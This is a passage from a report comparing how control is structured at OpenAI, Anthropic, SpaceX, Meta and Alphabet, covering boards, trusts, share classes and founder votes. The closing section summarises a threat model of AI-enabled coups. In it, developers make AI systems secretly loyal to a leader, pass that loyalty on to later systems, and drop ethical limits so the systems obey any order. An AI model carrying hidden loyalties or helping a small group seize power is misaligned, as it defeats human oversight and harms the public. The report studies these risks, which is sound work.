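Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor heads Sierra, a software company that works with OpenAI, according to the unsigned campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. These ties make the directors who have them less distant from management than the trustees of The Economist, whose only role is to protect the paper. They don't prove that any director would favour Altman or the investors over the mission.

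OpenAI says that the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who attend the company's meetings also know much more than outsiders would. Reuters' trustees, who were not on the company's board, seem to have accepted the Refinitiv separation without understanding how it would affect their powers. But a board of eleven could get that information with two or three shared directors instead of nine.

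The foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so Altman votes on who joins the board that oversees him. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fortune's report on the Harvard paper, describes the current board as Altman's own choice. That is too simple, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023 and still has a seat. But no director who has joined since that vote has had to oppose Altman in public.

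### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever let self-appointed guardians override profit-seeking investors for the sake of a mission at odds with profit. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which foundations also control, because those foundations need the companies' profits to pay for their charitable work. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

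When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an eleven-member board whose nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a short period, though it had also just reported disappointing results, so the boycott explains only part of the fall. The directors had wanted the sales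 to stop when the licence ran out at the end of 2022, but that year Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business there.

The directors sued, settled and in 2024 sued again. The settlement shows how much influence one guardian can acquire. It let the chair, Anuradha Mittal, choose the charities that would receive $5 million from Unilever, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent.

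Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both chosen by the parent. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the others. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

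Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will both harm investors and defeat their own purpose. They say OpenAI's 2023 board ran into it too. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and safety-minded researchers including Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies.

The OpenAI half of this argument is weaker than the Ben & Jerry's half because it assumes that the directors dismissed Altman over safety, and the paper concedes that they may have had other reasons. The law firm's 2024 review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not safety concerns. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left to start companies anyway.

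The two boards also stand in different places, which matters more for the question of control:

| | Ben & Jerry's board | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Below the owner | Above the company |
| Who picks the guardians | The guardians | The guardians |
| Power over management | Could object on mission and brand | Appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive |
| Who could rewrite the rules | The parent changed the bylaws, and the former directors dispute its right to do so | The company needs the foundation's approval |
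| How the guardians lost | The parent outlasted them | In 2023, staff and investors threatened to leave |

Magnum's manoeuvre would not work at OpenAI, because the foundation's special shares let it block changes to the company's bylaws. The pressure on OpenAI's directors comes from staff and investors, who can withdraw their work or their money, and a charter cannot forbid that. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will soon repeat the 2023 firing of Sam Altman. Rivals have caught up, staff could leave, and the foundation profits from the company's growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the size of the foundation's stake at the end of 2025. Because the foundation gains so much from a rising share price, it has a financial reason not to provoke a crisis.

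### OpenAI's case, and the planned listing

OpenAI says that its structure lets it raise capital and recruit staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The text of the charter gives this claim some support. A charity appoints the company's whole board, and the directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety. Anthropic's trust elects most but not all of that company's directors, and a supermajority of investors can dismiss the trust. OpenAI can also say that state officials reviewed its terms for about a year and can enforce them. Its case is weaker on the people who hold these powers, because the charity's board and the company's board overlap.

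OpenAI said on June 8, 2026, that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. O'Brien quotes the company as saying it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while". At the time, investors valued it at $852 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the charter since the restructuring, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. OpenAI will probably need the foundation's written approval to sell voting shares to the public, which would let the foundation insist that both be kept.

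A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, investors must own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue its directors for failing to balance its duties. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion of shares. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Such suits would rarely succeed, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. But they would let investors put pressure on the directors, which few can do now.

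Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a good price. California would have to consent. The attorneys general of both states are elected, so their successors could accept terms that they refused.

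## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and a vote shared by the founders

OpenAI's charity appoints the whole board of its business, but at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, two groups elect the directors. A trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven, and the seven co-founders elect the other three through a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Anyone who wanted to control the company alone would have to win over people in both groups or get rid of the trust. The founders appear to be able to overrule the trust if the employees agree.

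### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits but lets its holder elect and remove directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised money. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then.

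*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a post from AI Lab Watch, a site that assessed AI companies' safety practices, gives the timetable in the charter. In the last phase, the trust could elect three of five directors. That phase would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

The trust was slow to use its rights. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce one, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then two trustees had left, and the trust had replaced neither. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. A reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than twice the sum that triggered the last phase. But according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the trust's directors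 became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, was appointed.

That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May and left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user called loops, explains that under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in early October, so for more than four months he had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. The charter for the listing gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, which include empty ones, so another vacancy could again leave it without a majority of the sitting directors.

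*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust has five trustee positions, one of them vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. With four in office, three people can decide who joins the trust. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

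### The argument that the trust was powerless

Anthropic said from the start that shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. AI Lab Watch cited this rule in a 2024 post arguing that the trust might be powerless. The trust agreement was secret, and nobody outside the company knew how large the supermajorities had to be or who held the votes.

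*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines the charter, which was later obtained from the state of Delaware. An amendment weakening the trust needed a special majority of shareholders and at least 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so any two could block it, and the trust would eventually elect three. This was better protection than expected, but it covered only the charter. If the trust agreement let shareholders dissolve the trust, they would not need to amend the charter, so *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that its main concerns still stood.

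The agreement let the company, and groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough, "enforce" the trust. This raised a concern that they could take it over, which eased when someone independent of Anthropic told the author that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules.

Anthropic justified the override by saying that the trust was an experiment and needed a failsafe in case the trustees misused their power. It said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. This reasonably explains why an override exists, but not whether it was easy to use. People could learn that only from the agreement, which Anthropic filed publicly with its listing documents in October 2026, more than two years after the criticism and three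 weeks after loops had again asked for it.

Investors saw the same feature as a strength. Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter, the law scholars who warned that guardians could harm investors, thought Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's, and that the key difference was investors' power to end Anthropic's trust.

### Five classes of shares

The listing changed who has that power. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a new class of stock for the founders, modeled on the one held by the founders of Palantir, a data analysis company. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock in the new charter.

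| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
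| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic closed the listing on November 20, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, privately bought another $26 billion of Class N shares.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before a slight dilution from extra shares sold in the listing. With one vote per share, the two would have had 28% of the votes, but their Class N shares carry none, which works like a voting cap of zero. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain votes.

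Anthropic also seems to have tried an ownership cap. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the contracts filed in October caps Amazon's stake at 12%. Amazon ended up with 14.6%, so either the cap measures something narrower than its total holding or the two companies loosened it.

### What 50.1% of the votes can do

The charter fixes Class F at 50.1% of the total vote, so its number of votes varies with the number of Class A votes. If the Class A shares carry V votes in total, Class F carries 50.1/49.9 × V, or about 1.004V. Even if every Class A holder votes against the founders, they win by about 0.004V.

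In practice the margin would be much wider, because the Class F share always counts in full and many small shareholders don't vote. If holders of 70% of the Class A shares vote, Class F has 1.004V of the 1.704V votes cast, or 58.9%. At 50% turnout, it has 66.8%.

Selling more shares does not weaken the founders either. If Amazon and Google sold everything and their shares became Class A, V would grow by at least a third, and the votes of the founders' single share would grow with it. Holders of ordinary super-voting shares, by contrast, see their percentage of the vote fall whenever the company issues new voting stock. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August 2026, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Excluding non-voting shares, that would be roughly 3% of the Class A votes and between 1%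 and 2% of the general vote.

The general vote elects three directors and the trust elects the other four, though Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill three seats on its own, as many as the founders can.

### How many founders it takes

A company called Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Its members are the seven founders: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Any four of them decide how the company votes the whole share, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Four people can therefore cast 50.1% of the votes, even if the other three disagree.

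If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if one founder has left, the other six are split three to three, and Class A votes 60 to 40 for a proposal, Class F adds about 0.602V for and 0.402V against, and the proposal passes with 60%. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide when the founders are deadlocked, and no founder has a casting vote.

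The number needed falls as founders leave:

| Continuing founders | Founders needed to direct Class F |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 or fewer | None, if the share has lapsed |

The last row depends on when the Class F share lapses. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that this happens once most of the co-founders are no longer involved. If "most" means four of the seven, the share lapses when three remain, so using it always requires at least three people to agree. The lapse rule does more to prevent single-person control than the majority rule does. If the share lasted until only one founder was left, that founder alone would have 50.1% of the votes.

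Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that each of the seven voting founders may name a confidential, ranked list of successors. Outsiders can't know who would inherit a founder's role, and the protection would weaken if one person could ever hold two of the seven votes. Mann has no say over the share, although he has worked at Anthropic since it began and the company still calls him a co-founder.

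Two of the seven founders are siblings. If they always voted together, they would win unless at least four of the other five voted against them. Those five could divide between yes and no in 32 ways, and the siblings would be on the winning side in 26 of them.

### Who can remove the trust

Either the trust's four directors or the founders can block an ordinary charter amendment, the directors by refusing to propose it and the founders by refusing to approve it. The trust could also normally use its class vote to block an attempt to strip Class T of its powers.

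Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, outside investors could have ended the trust with a large enough supermajority. They now together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win a general vote without the founders.

Employees vote through Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the class would cast tie-breaking votes on some issues. Popular AI describes its role as a vote on specified protections. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

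Class E gives Anthropic's staff a formal way to apply the kind of pressure that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. Staff who side with the founders against the trust can vote instead of threatening to destroy the company. This is more orderly, and it could protect Anthropic from a trust that had begun to make bad decisions. But it also makes the trust weakest when a popular chief executive has the staff's support, which is when a company most needs such a trust.

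How much Class E restrains the founders depends on whether employees would ever vote against them. Employees are less independent than the trustees, because the founders run the company that hires, pays and promotes them. But there are far more employees than trustees, and a founder would have to make the case to them openly.

### One founder, an outside buyer, and seven founders together

A founder who wanted control would need the support of three other founders to direct the Class F vote, and would then have only three board seats. The trust's four directors could dismiss a chief executive who went too far.

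Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has advantages that the other founders lack. He votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, Rijo reports. He is also his co-founders' boss. If founders who leave Anthropic lose their say over Class F, as Mowshowitz's account of the share implies, he could gain voting power by pushing opponents out. If four founders opposed him and two supported him, he would lose by four to three, but if two of his opponents then left, he would win by three to two. The board could stop him from forcing them out, but it could do little if they resigned, as Harold Evans did at The Times.

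Daniela Amodei, a founder, chairs the board and sits on the committee that receives notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts any "controlled company", which allows her to serve. Anthropic qualifies because its independent trust controls most of the board. The committee cannot veto new trustees, but the notice gives the founders an early chance to object.

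An outside buyer has almost no chance of gaining control. Buying every share sold in the listing would have cost about $100 billion at the closing price on November 20, and the buyer still could not have elected a single director. No one can simply buy the Class F share, because it belongs to the founders' company. A merger would need the board's approval and then the founders' votes. Murdoch won Dow Jones by offering a divided family a high price for its shares. Four of Anthropic's founders might accept such a price, but the trustees own no shares and would gain nothing from the sale.

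A buyer might try to get the technology without the company. Before the listing, according to loops, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands. The 2024 charter set the notice period for the share transfer at five calendar days. The trust would have had to act through its directors in that time, which is hard if one seat is empty. Still, the rule about models covers a gap that the Reuters trustees discovered too late, when Thomson Reuters moved its data business into Refinitiv.

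The structure is weakest against the founders acting together. They decide every general shareholder vote and elect three directors, and if they persuade the employees they can overrule the trust. Without the employees' support, they remain a minority on the board. Control by seven people who agree still differs from control by one, but it would differ less if the other six came to defer to the chief executive, which no charter can prevent.

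### Suppliers with contracts in place of votes

The Independent gave up its ownership limit when it needed money. Anthropic itself raised about $117 billion, after costs, from the listing and the private sale without giving the new investors any control. Zinner puts Anthropic's committed payments for the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, so the company should not need a rescuer soon. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing.

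Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for equipment rent, at 9% interest, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Google can tie some of its financing to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But if the company's revenue fell far short of its plans, a supplier could ask for changes to the charter in return for easier terms, and the founders, the board and perhaps the employees would have to decide whether to agree.

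### The debate over the listing charter

Wise called seven people a "concerningly small" number to control Anthropic and complained that public shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. Anthropic says in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Popular AI wrote that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns while leaving decisions about safety and access with a small group.

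Anthropic's answer is a weak argument for permanent control because it rests on the character of seven particular people. Ilya Sutskever rejected that kind of argument when Elon Musk sought control of OpenAI in 2017. But Anthropic's charter partly addresses Sutskever's objection. It requires several founders to agree, limits them to a minority of the board, and ends their special share when enough of them are gone. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over afterward.

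When Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. An outsider who bought most of the Class A shares could then win the three seats that ordinary shareholders elect, but this would take several years, and the trust would still elect the majority. If the trust's share were also gone, the outsider would need to win at least two annual elections to control the board. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but the outsider would choose the directors who interpret them.

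Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions, which overstates its formal power. Popular AI notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

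Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and vote on Class E matters. Public shareholders can also sue more easily. A suit over the directors' balancing duties requires holding $2 million of shares, which was about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the listing price.

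Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members are distinguished, but most of those named in 2026 come from outside AI. OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can halt a model's release, but Anthropic's trustees have no such power. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both and can remove them.

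## SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet: charters that give founders control

Elon Musk alone casts more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which became an AI developer in February 2026 when it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent. All four men rely on super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. Musk was able to buy Twitter in 2022 because it had no such shares. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree before they can cast their 50.1% of the votes.

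### Who holds the votes

| | SpaceX (June 2026) | Meta (early 2025) | Alphabet (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per share | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class C 0 | Class A 1, Class B 10 | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class C 0 |
| Founders' share of the company | Musk, about 46% | Zuckerberg, about 13.5% | Page and Brin, about 6% in Class B shares, plus Class C |
| Founders' share of the votes | 82.4% | About 61% | About 52% together |
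| Date on which the extra votes end | None | None | None |

At all three companies, a Class B share generally converts to a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. Founders can therefore lose control by selling, but not simply because time passes. Some transfers for family and estate planning don't trigger conversion, which matters most when a founder dies. Meta has told investors that Zuckerberg's shares would go to whomever he designates. SpaceX's permitted transfers include some to relatives and family trusts.

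Google's 2004 prospectus set a stricter rule, under which Class B shares lose their extra votes when their holder dies. It made an exception that let either founder leave voting control of his shares to the other. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so no single person controls Alphabet now. If one of them died after using the exception, the survivor could have a majority.

### Who can remove Musk

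SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive, though boards normally have that power even when the chief executive could replace the directors afterwards. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, describes a charter that requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds about 92% of the Class B shares. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter from fund overseers who objected that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

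Class B holders also vote as a separate class to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five seats on a board of eight. All shareholders elect the rest together, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. Like Anthropic, SpaceX counts as a controlled company, so it does not need a majority of independent directors.

SpaceX shareholders who object can do little. They need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue directors on the company's behalf, whereas $2 million of shares is enough for a balancing suit at Anthropic. A regulator or a court could still act. In 2018 Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years to settle a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

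### How few shares Musk needs

SpaceX expected to have 7,380 million Class A and 5,696 million Class B shares after the listing. The final terms, in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), matched the size and price that the preliminary prospectus had assumed. Leaving out his unexercised options, Musk had 849 million Class A shares and 5,219 million Class B shares:

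- All votes: 7,380 + (10 × 5,696) = about 64,337 million.
- Musk's votes: 849 + (10 × 5,219) = about 53,040 million, or 82.4%.

If he sold all his Class A shares and kept only *x* million of his Class B shares, the Class B shares he sold would drop to one vote each. Other holders would still have their 477 million Class B shares. The total would then be 17,365 + 9*x* million votes, of which he would have 10*x* million. He would have a majority as long as *x* was more than about 1,579 million, or 12.1% of the company's shares. He could therefore sell almost three-quarters of his shares and keep control of shareholder votes.

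He needs even less to control the board, because a majority of the Class B shares is enough to elect most of the directors and keep him in his job.

| What Musk keeps | Share of the company | Share of all votes | What he controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything he held at the listing | 46.4% | 82.4% | Every director and every ordinary resolution |
| 1,579 million Class B shares | 12.1% | Just over 50% | The same |
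| Only his 1,302 million restricted shares | 10.0% | 44.8% | Most of the board, and his own removal |
| 477 million Class B shares | 3.6% | 22.0% | Most of the board, and his own removal |

The restricted shares in the third row are the oddest because Musk can already vote all of them, although he has not yet met the goals for earning them. The board granted them in 2026. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market values and on data centres away from Earth. Together they carry about a fifth of the company's votes, and they would let him choose most of the directors even if he sold every other share he owns.

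He would still have 78% of the votes without the restricted shares, so his control does not depend on them today. They would help him keep control if he sold or gave away his other shares.

### Twitter's poison pill

Twitter had one class of shares, each with one vote, and no controlling shareholder. In early April 2022 Musk disclosed a stake of about 9%. The board offered him a seat if he agreed to own no more than 14.9%, in effect a contractual ownership cap. He declined, and on 14 April he offered to buy the whole company for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion in total.

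The next day the directors adopted a poison pill that would last one year. If anyone bought 15% or more without the board's approval, every other shareholder could buy new shares at half price. Suppose a buyer holds 15 of 100 shares, and the other shareholders buy one new share for each of the 85 they own. The buyer's stake falls to 15 of 185 shares, or 8.1%, and loses much of its value. Buyers almost never trigger a pill, because the threat of this dilution deters them.

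The pill therefore stopped Musk from taking control by buying shares on the market or directly from shareholders, but he could still negotiate with the directors, who had said when they adopted it that they could exempt any deal they approved. On 21 April he disclosed $46.5 billion of financing, which made the offer credible. The board accepted it at his original price on 25 April, ten days after adopting the pill.

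Twitter's directors had to get a good price, and they had no duty to keep the company out of one person's hands. Musk's offer was 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake, and no one made a better offer. When he tried to withdraw in July, the board sued to make him complete the purchase. Shareholders approved the sale in September with more than 98% of the votes cast, and Musk took over in October and became the sole director.

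A 15% ownership cap in Twitter's charter probably wouldn't have stopped the sale either, since shareholders voted so heavily for the sale that they would presumably have voted to delete the cap. Stopping the sale would have required a guardian like the Reuters trustees, with a veto and a reason other than price to use it, and even those trustees approved the buyer of Reuters.

### From Twitter to SpaceX

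xAI acquired Twitter, which Musk had renamed X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in each. In three and a half years, Twitter went from having no controlling owner to being part of a company in which nobody but Musk can dismiss him as chief executive.

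Super-voting shares make further deals of this kind easy because SpaceX can pay with Class A shares, which barely reduce Musk's percentage of the votes. In 2026 it bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) calculated that the deal would reduce his share of the votes by less than one percentage point. The article also argued that the xAI purchase was a great deal for xAI and significantly diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders. Those shareholders could not have outvoted Musk.

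Musk may also gain majority control of Tesla by merging it with SpaceX. He held just under 20% of Tesla's shares in June 2026. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, reported that a merger could leave him with 56% of the votes in the combined company. The two companies had not settled terms by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). A deal needs the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, so Musk would need votes from other shareholders. But as The Motley Fool pointed out, SpaceX could offer them a very high premium without endangering his majority. Shareholders at Dow Jones and Twitter both gave up control for a high premium.

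### The case for founder control

Page and Brin gave the classic defence of super-voting shares in a letter to investors in Google's 2004 prospectus. They compared managers who chase quarterly targets to "a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour", and argued that founders with secure control can make investments that take years to pay off. They also argued that similar shares at newspaper companies, including Dow Jones, protected serious work from fluctuating profits, though the family that controlled Dow Jones sold it to Rupert Murdoch in 2007.

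Zuckerberg has made the same argument from experience. He told employees in 2019 that without voting control he would probably have been fired in 2006 for refusing to sell the company to Yahoo. Yahoo had offered about $1 billion, and Meta is now worth more than a thousand times that.

Control also let Zuckerberg spend heavily on virtual reality. Meta's virtual reality division lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024. Investors could not vote him out, but they could sell their shares, and Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. That November he began large layoffs, and the price recovered the following year. Investors could therefore influence a founder with 61% of the votes, at least one who cared about the share price and paid his staff partly in shares.

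*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, finds that companies with unequal votes list at higher valuations than comparable companies with equal votes, but that this advantage fades over the following years. This pattern gives the founders' argument some support, because a founder's vision is probably worth most at the start. It also supports putting an end date on founders' extra votes, which none of the three charters does.

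Other studies distinguish how much of a company founders own from how many votes they control. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, in *Extreme Governance* (2010), found that American companies were worth more when insiders owned more of them and less when insiders had more of the votes. By the ownership measure, Musk's 46% stake is more reassuring than Page and Brin's much smaller one, although he has far more power.

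The index company MSCI found in 2018 that shares in companies with unequal voting rights had beaten the market over the previous decade. A few very successful technology companies may account for much of that result, and nobody can know how those companies would have done with equal voting rights.

Crowe summarises the investors' side in *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper for the Council of Institutional Investors, which campaigns for equal votes. He cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with unequal votes and buy more shares when those companies merge their share classes. An earlier paper by the council found that companies combining unequal votes with staggered board terms underperformed stock indices.

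Crowe also sets out the opposing view, that companies and investors should be free to agree on whatever structure suits them and that bad structures will do worse in the market. There is some evidence of this pressure: the investment firm Carlyle switched to equal votes in 2019, partly to qualify for indices that guide more than $7 trillion of investment. But the index provider that had excluded new companies with unequal votes has since reversed its policy, so founders now risk less by choosing them.

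### Why votes on equal voting fail

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet regularly propose replacing the share classes with one vote per share, and the proposals always lose. At Meta's 2019 meeting, the proposal won about a quarter of the votes cast, or, according to press calculations, roughly 83% of the votes that insiders did not control. At Alphabet, such proposals typically get about 30%. Since Page and Brin cast more than half of all votes and oppose the proposals, at least 60% of the remaining votes must be in favour.

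The founders can defeat the proposals on their own. With 61% of the votes, Zuckerberg would win even if every other shareholder opposed him. A proposal that passed would only be advice to the directors, whom the founders elect, and the Class B holders could still block the resulting amendment in a class vote.

Outside shareholders have had more success in court. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stake and keep control. His votes carried the plan at the shareholders' meeting, but investors sued, and the company dropped it in September 2017, days before the trial. The plan also included a clause, missing from the current charter, that would have ended the super-voting rights if Zuckerberg left the company's leadership under certain conditions, so investors lost that limit when the company dropped the plan.

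At SpaceX, a shareholder proposal to give all shares equal votes may never reach a meeting, because its sponsors must hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. A 3% stake is worth $53 billion, and few investors other than Musk own that much.

Equal voting would remove the founders' guaranteed majorities, but it would not by itself prevent single-person control. Twitter gave every share one vote, and a buyer with enough money acquired them all. Crowe's paper treats voting caps and golden shares as departures from one share, one vote as well, because they separate votes from ownership.

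## Whether ownership caps and golden shares could bind an AI developer

Most objections to founder control come from investors worried about their returns. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could let a single person or a very small group seize control of a country. If they are right, control of an AI developer also matters to people who will never own shares in one.

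### Why a leader might need fewer people

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike, which keeps power spread across society. Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence in three ways:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- A chief executive whose engineers were AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that an army buys.
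- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a leader might not need to control a whole army.

A developer also depends on its staff, who can threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, but staff could also do it to stop one. If AI did most of a developer's research, departures would do less damage, and the formal right to appoint and dismiss people would matter more.

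The argument depends on AI surpassing top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. Anyone who doubts this will happen soon can discount the risk, though that doubt becomes harder to sustain as models improve. Others may expect competition to limit the danger, since a company with equally capable rivals would struggle to overpower anyone. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but thinks executives or officials could exploit their positions even if several companies had equally capable AI.

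Developers could also train their systems to put the law above orders from company leaders. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to do so and their leaders to resist. In one of its scenarios, some engineers ask for ethical limits on a new system, managers object that the limits would hurt productivity, and the finished system carries out any legal order.

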